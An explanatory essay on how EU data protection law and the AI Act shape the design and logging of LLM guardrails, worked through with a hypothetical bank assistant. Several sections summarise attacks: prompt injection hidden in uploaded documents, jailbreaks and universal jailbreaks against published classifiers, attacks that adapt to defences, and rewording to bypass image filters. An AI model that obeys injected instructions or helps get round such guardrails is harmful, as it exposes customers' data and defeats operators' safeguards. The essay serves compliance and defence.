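# How EU data protection law and the AI Act shape the design of LLM guardrails

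## Guardrails, their logs and the two EU regulations

A guardrail is a control around a large language model that checks prompts, outputs or tool calls and can allow, change, block or flag them. (A tool call is a request by the model to run another program, such as a database search.) Companies install guardrails against misuse, attacks and harmful output. Two EU regulations affect their design. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts duties on the makers and users of AI systems according to what the systems are for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with information about living people. It matters for guardrails because people type a great deal of this information into chatbots.

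A hypothetical bank has a customer assistant that answers questions about accounts, cards and loans. The assistant uses a hosted model, meaning that the bank sends text to another company, which runs the model on its own servers. Customers log in before using the assistant, and they send it 50,000 prompts a day, or about 18 million a year. The assistant can call two tools, one that reads an account balance and one that freezes a card.

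### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a customer writes that she has been off work with depression, that her former husband still holds a card on their joint account, and that she wants the card frozen. An input filter checks this message before the model receives it. In production, the filter usually has several layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists them in order: a search for fixed patterns that takes little compute, then a model that classifies the message by meaning, then validators for business rules and output format. Where an attacker might build up a request over several messages, operators add a layer that tracks the conversation, which requires the earlier messages as well as the latest one.

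The customer is waiting while this happens, and *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a paper on fast filters, gives less than 50 milliseconds as the typical limit. It also reports that one classifier, used without training for the task, wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions that contained alarming keywords. The error rate should be much lower for ordinary banking traffic, but at the bank's volume, wrongly flagging even one message in a hundred would mean 500 wrong flags a day. Messages that mention depression are likely to be among them.

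The filter returns a verdict with a category, a score and an action. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, the documentation for a commercial service, lists categories such as hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and attacks on the prompt. For the first four, the operator sets the severity at which the classifier flags a text. The service can then annotate the text or block it.

If the verdict is "allow", the model receives the message, the bank's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Since the model is hosted, all of this text leaves the bank's own machines. The model then proposes to freeze the card. Microsoft's service can check the proposed call and the tool's response, though both checks are still in preview and work only for agents (models that act through tools). These checks handle data that the customer never typed, such as the card number and the account holder's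 details. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual of a programming library, also describes an option to hold a tool call for approval instead of passing or refusing it. Freezing another person's card seems a good case for that, and the employee who approves it will need to read at least part of the message.

The output filter comes last and reads the draft reply before the user sees it. In the design of *Persona Guardrail* (2026), it may stop a bad answer even when an attack has already influenced the agent. The system then writes its log. A reviewer may open the entry days later to decide whether a block was right or to reconstruct an attack, and can rely only on what the log recorded.

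All of these checks have to read text to judge it, but they don't have to store it. A filter can hold a message in memory for a few milliseconds, return a verdict and discard the message, so the bank can decide what each check reads separately from what the log stores.

### Levels of telemetry

Moderation telemetry is the name for the records a guardrail produces. They range from bare totals to complete conversations:

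| Level | What the record holds | What remains of the customer's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts | Totals per category and period | One more self-harm flag in the day's tally |
| Verdicts and metadata | One entry per check: time, model, category, score, action, often a conversation number | "14:02, self-harm, low, allowed", and the name of the tool |
| Redacted text | The wording without names and other sensitive details | A request to freeze the card of an unnamed person |
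| Full text, stored apart | A reference in the log; the text sits in a separate store with its own access rules | Everything, for the few who may open the store |
| Full text in the log | Prompt, reply and tool data next to the technical fields | Everything, for anyone who can read the log |

The two lowest rows hold the same text but differ in who can access it. That difference matters in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft common format for recording calls to AI models. For every call, the format requires the type of operation and the name of the model's supplier. It recommends token counts (a measure of text length) and calls for a conversation number where one exists. Prompts, replies and tool arguments are optional and carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Software that follows the format should leave them out by default.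 For operators who want the text in production, where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere and logging a reference to it. It considers full text in the log best suited to settings such as testing before launch, or to storage that already meets the privacy rules.

### The GDPR in plain words

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It applies to "processing", which includes reading and checking data as well as storing it. The GDPR therefore covers the bank's input filter even if the filter stores nothing.

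Any processing needs a legal ground. One candidate for security work is legitimate interest, which requires a lawful interest, real necessity, and a balance that does not favour the person concerned. Three further principles shape a guardrail directly:

- Purpose limitation: an organisation collects data for a stated purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Prompts kept to investigate attacks are not free material for marketing.
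- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
- Storage limitation: the organisation may keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs.

Stricter rules apply to special category data, such as data on health, sex life, religion or political opinions. The customer's remark about depression falls into this category, even though the bank never asked for it. Her message also contains personal data about her former husband, who has not written to the assistant and may not know it exists.

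A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the simplest case, the bank is the controller and the company hosting the model is its processor. Pseudonymisation and anonymisation both reduce what a record reveals. Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers so that only someone with separately kept information can recognise the person, and the data remain personal for anyone who holds that information. Anonymisation changes the data so that no one reasonably likely to try can identify anybody, and the GDPR no longer applies to the result.

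### The AI Act's categories and roles

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems may operate if they meet strict requirements. A third group, which includes chatbots, has transparency duties that require people to be told they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems have few or no duties. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which are broadly capable models that companies build their products on.

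An organisation's duties also depend on its role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system professionally. The invented bank is probably both, because it built its assistant on someone else's model and runs it under its own brand. The company that developed the model is the provider of a general-purpose model.

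Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not answering customers' questions. According to a recital of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, credit assessment is listed because such systems determine access to money and to services like housing and electricity, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The example therefore needs a variant, also invented, in which the assistant scores the creditworthiness of consumer loan applicants.

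According to the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, an assistant may explain the terms on a credit application, and even indicate how particular answers could affect the chance of approval, without becoming high-risk, as long as it takes no part in the assessment itself. The law firm William Fry, in *High risk AI in financial services*, reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. On that reading, if the bank added scoring to its general assistant, all 50,000 daily prompts would pass through a high-risk system, including questions about opening hours.

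The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so splitting a product on paper does not avoid high-risk classification. Only parts that are genuinely separable and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose are excluded. On that reading, a guardrail classifier that can block or rewrite a credit assessment would probably count as part of the high-risk system. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the draft guidelines state that adding it does not by itself remove a system from that category.

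### Full records or the least data

Security staff have good reasons to want the full text. Their main worry is prompt injection, which is text, typed by a user or hidden in a document, that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it may never be fully preventable, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. He advises operators to limit what an attacker could achieve and to log enough to detect an attack, "potentially including full input and output" along with tool use. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls can give an early warning.

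The same article cautions against filters that block known bad phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. If some attacks will always get past the filter, a log that keeps only blocked text will miss the prompts an investigator most needs, which are ones the filter allowed.

Yet keeping everything is hard to reconcile with data minimisation. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and in that time the bank would collect about nine million customer messages. Nearly all would be harmless, but some would disclose illness, debt or a divorce, and the collection would be worth stealing. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data secure, so part of the conflict is within the GDPR itself. The bank needs enough logs to notice an intruder reading its customers' accounts, but extra logs give the intruder more to read.

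The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* suggests an option between logging everything and logging nothing. It recommends logging who used the tool and when, which sources the tool opened, what actions it took, what administrators changed, and the prompt, with sensitive data redacted where appropriate. For an assistant that can freeze cards, the record of actions may well be enough to detect harm. Working out how an attack succeeded, however, depends on the prompt's exact wording, and redaction can remove the part that mattered.

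The AI Act does not resolve this in favour of security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act's duties. Apart from special provisions on bias detection and supervised test environments, the Act leaves the GDPR untouched. The Omnibus addresses both demands in its recital on the new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. The recital lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards and states that providers who track misuse should do so in full compliance with privacy law. An operator therefore has to satisfy both regulations with the same log.

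### What applies when

The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

| Applies from | Rules |
| --- | --- |
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including disclosure by chatbots |
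| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on intimate images and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to a comparison by the law firm Cooley. The European Union postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national supervisory authorities. The law restricting the bank's logs therefore already applies, while the AI Act's logging and robustness requirements for the credit variant are a year away.

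The new duties could apply even later to some systems. The amended Article 111, in the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems already in service before the start date until their design changes significantly, with a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A credit variant launched in November 2027 could thus run for years without the new duties. However, operators constantly change guardrails in response to new attacks, and the article doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as "significant". It is therefore unclear whether a new classifier in the input filter would end the exemption.

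## What the AI Act requires of robustness and cybersecurity, and from whom

Article 15 of the AI Act governs how well a guardrail must work, but only if the guardrail is part of a high-risk system. It does not cover the bank's general assistant. It will cover the credit variant from 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for existing systems applies. The article's five paragraphs, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contain no percentage, test or list of approved controls.

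### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". One reading they offer is that a system performs consistently if its measured accuracy or robustness varies little over time. For a guardrail, that would mean running the same tests after every change, including changes the bank didn't make. For example, if the hosting company updates the model, the bank's output filter will have to classify a kind of text it hasn't processed before.

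Paragraph 2 leaves the measuring methods to future benchmarks, which the Commission has to encourage. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. If 50 of the bank's 50,000 daily prompts are attacks, a filter that allowed everything would be right 99.9% of the time, so a useful declaration has to give the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. Nolte and colleagues also read the Act's annex on technical documentation as calling for separate accuracy figures for the groups of people on whom the system is used. A filter that works well on average may do badly on customers writing in a second language.

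Paragraph 4 covers robustness against accidents, such as a filter misreading a customer's clumsy phrasing, and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity against attacks, such as a message worded to fool the filter. The wording is stricter for accidents, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have more control over their own faults than over what strangers do. Taken literally, the bank must then take more care to avoid wrongly blocking a customer than to avoid letting an attacker through, though its security team probably doesn't set priorities that way.

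Paragraph 4 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans. These matter when the input filter crashes or takes too long, because the bank must already have decided whether to let messages through unchecked or hold them. For a credit assessment, handing the application to an employee seems safer.

The same paragraph deals with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch. A bank that retrains its filter only on messages the filter has flagged creates such a loop, because the attacks the filter missed never enter the training data. Reviewing a random sample of allowed messages would correct this, but someone would then be reading the messages of customers who did nothing suspicious.

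### From named attacks to guardrail functions

Paragraph 5 lists the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Guardrails can do much more about some of them than about others.

| Attack in Article 15 | What it could look like at the bank | What the guardrail can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | Someone plants misleading examples among the messages that retrain the filter | Hold new examples back until an employee has checked them |
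| Model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) | The bank downloads a classifier with a hidden weakness | Little during use, beyond a second check that relies on a different component |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to cause a mistake) | An applicant words a message so that the model misjudges it | Input and output filters, and tracking across the conversation |
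| Confidentiality attacks (extracting protected information) | A user coaxes out another customer's details or the bank's standing instructions | Scan replies for such data, and limit how often one account may ask |
| Model flaws | The model obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded payslip | Scan documents, restrict the tools, and hold risky calls for approval |

The list doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, does. The draft calls typed instructions direct injection and hidden ones indirect injection. It defines a model flaw as an exploitable weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. The missing boundary between instructions and data, which David C described, seems to fit that definition.

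Article 15 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that does not neatly fit a logged-in customer. The bank has authorised her to use the assistant, though not to change how it behaves. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety limits, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. The draft standard also treats crafted input from someone using the system directly as an attack. A provider would be unwise to assume that Article 15 excludes attacks by logged-in customers.

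Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which fixed rules written by people replace the AI model. If a weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. Prompt injection is specific to AI because it would disappear if a menu of buttons replaced the assistant. A stolen administrator password would work just as well against the menu, so it is an ordinary security problem. The guardrail's classifier is usually an AI model too and can have its own AI-specific weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component individually before judging the whole system, which would mean that the guardrail needs its own tests.

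The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A filter that silently blocks bad prompts only prevents attacks. Some kind of record is also needed so that the bank can connect events over time to detect a campaign, and so that someone can understand what went wrong and resolve the weakness. Article 15 does not specify what the record must contain, and it does not require the bank to keep the full text of prompts.

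### Providers, deployers and changes of role

Article 15 binds the provider. If a smaller lender licenses the bank's credit variant and uses it under the bank's name, the bank, as provider, has to build and test the guardrail, and the lender is a deployer with the lighter duties of Article 26.

The lender must take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, and assign competent people to oversee the system. It must monitor how the system operates and pass relevant information to the bank. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the bank and the supervisory authority. It must also report serious incidents. Under the Act, financial institutions meet the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law.

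This division partly fills a gap that Nolte and colleagues identify. Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for organisational measures as well, insofar as the instructions call for them. If the bank wants the lender to review a certain kind of alert within a day, or never to switch off the output filter, it should therefore put that in the instructions.

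Under Article 25, the lender becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third is the easiest to do by accident. For example, the lender would take on a provider's duties just by writing a paragraph of instructions telling the bank's general assistant to rank loan applicants.

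A "substantial" modification is one that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (its formal check against the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Guardrails need frequent updates, so a sensible provider describes in advance which rules, thresholds and classifiers it expects to change and how it will test them. A lender that then lowers a threshold within the permitted range should remain a deployer, but removing the filter would probably make it a provider.

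The AI Omnibus expanded the original provider's duties when someone else takes over its role. Under the amended Article 25, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the original provider must supply adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. The bank has good reason to state this restriction in the general assistant's instructions, and can reinforce it with a filter that refuses requests to score applicants.

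The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with its suppliers, who may include the company hosting the model and the guardrail vendor. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models, so a bank that installs a free filter may have to measure the filter's failure rates itself. Under the Omnibus, breaches of these cooperation duties can now lead to fines.

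### Security duties that apply now

Security law already applies to the general assistant, even before the credit variant's deadline arrives. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to secure personal data to a level appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Possible measures include pseudonymisation, encryption and regular testing of whether the security works. If an injected instruction makes the assistant reveal a stranger's balance, the bank has a personal data security problem, however the AI Act classifies the assistant. Article 32 also covers the guardrail's logs. The draft standard calls unauthorised access to what people have typed into a model "model input theft".

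Article 55 places further duties on companies that develop the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this status for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must test the models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties already apply, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

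Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show how they comply. Its safety chapter lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a mitigation, along with training a model to refuse. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 requires a provider to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A provider that uses a filter but lacks the staff time to read its alerts would be unlikely to meet this commitment.

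The bank can benefit from the model provider's safeguards, but it still needs its own. The provider looks for systemic dangers, such as help with weapons, and has no particular reason to know that one customer shouldn't see another's overdraft.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The Omnibus also added Article 42(3), which covers high-risk AI systems that fall within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Such a system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act.

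This route has three conditions: the product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet them too, and the manufacturer must demonstrate in the EU declaration of conformity the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of the third condition, a manufacturer with secure passwords and prompt updates still has to show that it dealt with poisoning and evasion. The accuracy and robustness requirements also still apply.

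Two of the essential requirements apply directly to moderation telemetry. The first is data minimisation, which requires manufacturers to process only the data necessary for the product's purpose. The second requires them to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, and to let users opt out. A manufacturer taking this route has to satisfy both.

The bank may not be able to use the route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products and the remote processing they depend on. An app that customers install could qualify along with the servers behind it, but an assistant that exists only on a website probably could not. There is also a nine-day gap between the start of the AI Act's duties for credit scoring and the start of the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements on 11 December 2027. The standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act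 are still being published. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported the start of an approval process in August, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first publication to 18 November 2026.

### The standards in December 2026

The drafters of the AI Act expected technical standards to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. So far it has cited one, a standard on quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports its citation in October. In October 2026 the European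 Parliament's research service described the rest as still under development.

For guardrails, the most important of these is prEN 18282. The German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on it until 15 July 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. To speed up their AI work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts skip the final vote after a positive consultation. Under that procedure, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so providers may at first work with a text that has weaknesses the committee already knows about.

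For each attack in Article 15, the draft separately addresses how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It defines detection as identifying attacks and attempted attacks by monitoring, analysing behaviour or data, or noticing deviations from normal operation. Because the definition includes attempts, a guardrail should register the attacks it blocked as well as those that got through. The definition does not require keeping full prompts. For some attacks, a sudden rise in blocked messages from one account could be enough for detection.

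Work on the robustness standard is further behind. DIN opened its project for the robustness part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* only on 4 August 2026, and began a project on accuracy the same day. The bank may therefore get a European standard on defending against attackers well before it gets one on ordinary mistakes, even though Article 15 words its requirement on mistakes more strictly.

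ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, already has a finished standard, EN 304 223, from early 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. It requires operators to log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and repairs, and recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and, where useful, monitor the model's internal states. It does not specify whether a "user action" includes the wording of a prompt. Following the standard may help the bank show good practice under the GDPR, but it does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

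### How well guardrails perform

Some of the best public measurements come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Sharma and colleagues described its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. To train these filters, the company wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content and used language models to generate examples of both. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the model produces it and can stop it midway. A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026.

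| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the filters read | Prompt and reply, separately | The reply together with the conversation, plus the model's internal activity |
| Result against attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 artificial attacks succeeded, against 86% without the filters | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing |
| False refusals | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
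| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a range of forbidden questions. When Anthropic opened a public demo of the first version in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

At the bank's volume, a rate of 0.38% would mean 190 extra refusals a day, and 0.05% would mean 25. The bank can't assume it would see those rates, because Anthropic built the filters mainly to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, a subject bank customers seldom raise. Telling a legitimate payment instruction from an injected one is a different problem. The false flags on legal questions in *COGNIT-Guard* show how badly a classifier can do on material it wasn't made for.

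The successor saves most of its computation by working in two stages. A lightweight check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more computation. Part of the first check uses signals from inside the model, which a customer of a hosted model normally can't see. The bank could copy the two-stage design with ordinary classifiers, but would have to rely on the hosting company for the internal signals. The improvement also came partly from checking the whole conversation, which can catch attacks that look harmless in pieces.

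Miss rates on a fixed set of attacks can understate the risk, because real attackers try again. If 4.4% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about even odds of success after 16 tries and almost a 90% chance after 50. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including filters, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of those defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

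*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published in early 2026 by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the attack needed was whether the filter had flagged each attempt. Its final prompts were hard to detect individually, but the search for them triggered a great many flags, so the researchers concluded that operators should look for patterns across many interactions as well as judging each one.

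That finding strengthens the case for keeping records, but not necessarily for keeping text. To notice hundreds of flags from one source, the bank needs verdicts, times and something that links them to an account. It would also need the wording of a few prompts to understand the attack that finally worked. A log of everything customers typed goes well beyond these needs.

### What "appropriate" can mean

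No filter catches everything, and the Act does not require one to. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 together with the Act's general rules, under which a provider considers the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and may leave some risk if that risk is acceptable. The draft standard likewise offers no guarantee against all attacks, and it lets a provider use another measure in place of a technique that is not reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice.

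The GDPR uses the same word, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted it. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. National courts must examine the actual measures and risks, and the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. Courts have yet to interpret Article 15 of the AI Act, but a similar approach would suit its wording.

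If so, the acceptable miss rate depends on how much harm a miss can cause. For an assistant that only explains loan terms, a filter that misses 4% of attacks may be good enough. The same filter would be a poor sole defence if a hidden sentence in a payslip could raise an applicant's credit score. In that case, the bank could keep uploaded documents away from the scoring step, or have an employee check the extracted figures against the original.

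Measures like these also help with data protection. If the bank's servers let the card tool act only on accounts the logged-in customer may control, an injected instruction can't make it act on a stranger's card, however the instruction is worded. The filter then has less to catch, and the bank has less reason to store everyone's messages in case the filter fails. A bank that gives its assistant broad powers and relies on monitoring to catch abuse will find it much harder to argue that it collects only the data it needs.

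The bank must still be able to prove that its guardrail works, but much of that proof can come from artificial prompts. Before each release, it can run thousands of invented attacks and ordinary questions through the system, and it can keep the results for years without storing any customer's words. Artificial tests will miss new attacks and some of the odd ways real people write, so the bank will probably need some real messages too, and the number should depend on what the artificial tests can't show.

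## The ban on systems that can generate intimate images without safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, some AI systems have been illegal to sell in the EU if they lack a guardrail, whether or not they are high-risk. Points (ba) and (bb) of the AI Act's Article 5(1) ban systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to ordinary image tools only if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards.

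### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, the social network X added picture editing to Grok, its AI assistant. Users soon flooded the site with sexualised fake images of women and girls, as Seck and Maier recount in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). Regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. In January, members of the European Parliament called for a ban. X announced changes, but these did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which cites Politico.

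Existing laws didn't fully cover these systems. The Digital Services Act can cover an image tool inside a large platform, but a standalone app that makes fake nudes from people's photos may fall outside it. The AI Act's labelling duty for deepfakes doesn't stop anyone from making them. In June 2026, the Parliament approved the AI Omnibus, which contains the new ban, by 423 votes to 57, as Stanciuc reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

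### The test for providers

Point (ba) covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Such material is lawful only if the person explicitly consents to that particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to pose nude does not count as consent to an AI-made video. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images. It has no exception for consent but allows a "without right" defence under national law. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), this defence can protect certain criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems.

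Article 5(1a), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, then narrows both points. The first test is whether producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A website that advertises undressing the people in uploaded photos meets that test, and terms of service forbidding misuse would hardly change that.

If the system has some other purpose, the ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

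- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The word "reproducible" seems to exclude a result that nobody can repeat, but a prompt that works whenever someone types it would count.

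Suppose the bank adds a tool that redraws a customer's photo as a design for her card. The bank doesn't intend it to produce nudity, but a customer could upload a colleague's picture and ask the tool to remove her clothes. If the underlying image model can do this, the outcome is foreseeable, and the bank needs working safeguards before it launches the tool. The ban covers placing systems on the market and putting them into service. It doesn't stop developers from building the technical capability, according to recital 12 of the Omnibus.

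### The narrower rule for deployers

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the forbidden material. Under Recital 12, an advertising agency may therefore keep using a poorly safeguarded image tool for product photos, because the provider is responsible for the missing safeguards, and accidentally generating a nude image is not a breach. Under the same recital, the ban does apply to an agency employee who bypasses a good filter to undress a model in a photo.

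Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but that is probably too broad. Only professional users count as deployers, so criminal law, rather than the ban, would normally apply to a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo at home. Seck and Maier note that an EU directive due to take effect in 2027 will require every member state to criminalise producing such images and then making them accessible to the public.

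### Which language-model products it reaches

The bank's current assistant is outside the ban because it produces only text. Point (ba) lists images, videos and audio, and recital 12 explains realism in terms of a person's face, voice or body. A sexual story about a named neighbour may break other laws, but it would be hard to classify as "similar material". The child abuse definitions in point (bb), which come from a 2011 directive, also mainly cover visual depictions and live performances.

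The ban can apply to a chatbot that can produce images or sound, even if a separate model generates the images. In the card-design tool, for example, the language model might only turn the customer's request into instructions for an image generator. The customer still receives one product, and the bank is its provider. A voice assistant that can imitate real people also needs safeguards, because the ban covers sexually explicit audio. A model that only describes uploaded photos doesn't generate any of the listed material.

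The ban also leaves out many harmful images. Recital 12 excludes cartoonish depictions and partly nude pictures where the intimate parts are covered. As Seck and Maier pointed out about the earlier proposals, many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis and so would not necessarily have been illegal under the ban. A provider can still set its filter to block such images.

### The safeguards in recital 12

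Recital 12 lists measures that safeguards "could include", so none of them is compulsory. They differ in how much they need to know about users. The examples below apply them to the card-design tool:

| Measure in recital 12 | Possible use in the card-design tool | User data needed during operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data cleaning | Remove sexual images before training the image model | None |
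| Refusal training | Train the model to decline requests to undress people | The request itself |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Limit the tool to fixed styles and backgrounds | The request itself |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Check the request, and perhaps the photo, before the model runs | Prompt and photo |
| Content classification and filtering | Check the finished picture for nudity | The picture |
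| Usage restrictions | Switch off edits to clothing, or cap the number of attempts | None, or a count per account |
| Abuse detection | Look for repeated attempts from one account | Verdicts linked to an account over time |
| Notice and action | Let a victim report a picture, then act on the report | The report and details about the victim |

Running a classifier on the finished picture is useful because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a nude image. If the bank blocks all realistic nudity, it doesn't have to identify the person in the picture or determine whether they are real or have consented. A card-design tool loses little by being that strict.

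A service for adult content can't use this option. Under Recital 12, a system intended for such material should allow "reliable collection and demonstration of consent", in compliance with the GDPR. A checkbox ticked by the person uploading the photo proves very little. Stronger proof might involve checking identity documents or comparing faces, but Seck and Maier warn that such checks carry privacy risks, particularly for sex workers. The provider would then hold a list linking named people to sexual images, and a leak of that list may be more dangerous than a leak of the prompts.

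Safeguards must be both reasonable and adequate. Under Recital 12, what is reasonable depends on the specific system, so the provider of a small photo app need not take every measure a large laboratory does. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system will generate the material. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. Rewording a refused request or translating it into another language surely counts as such an attempt.

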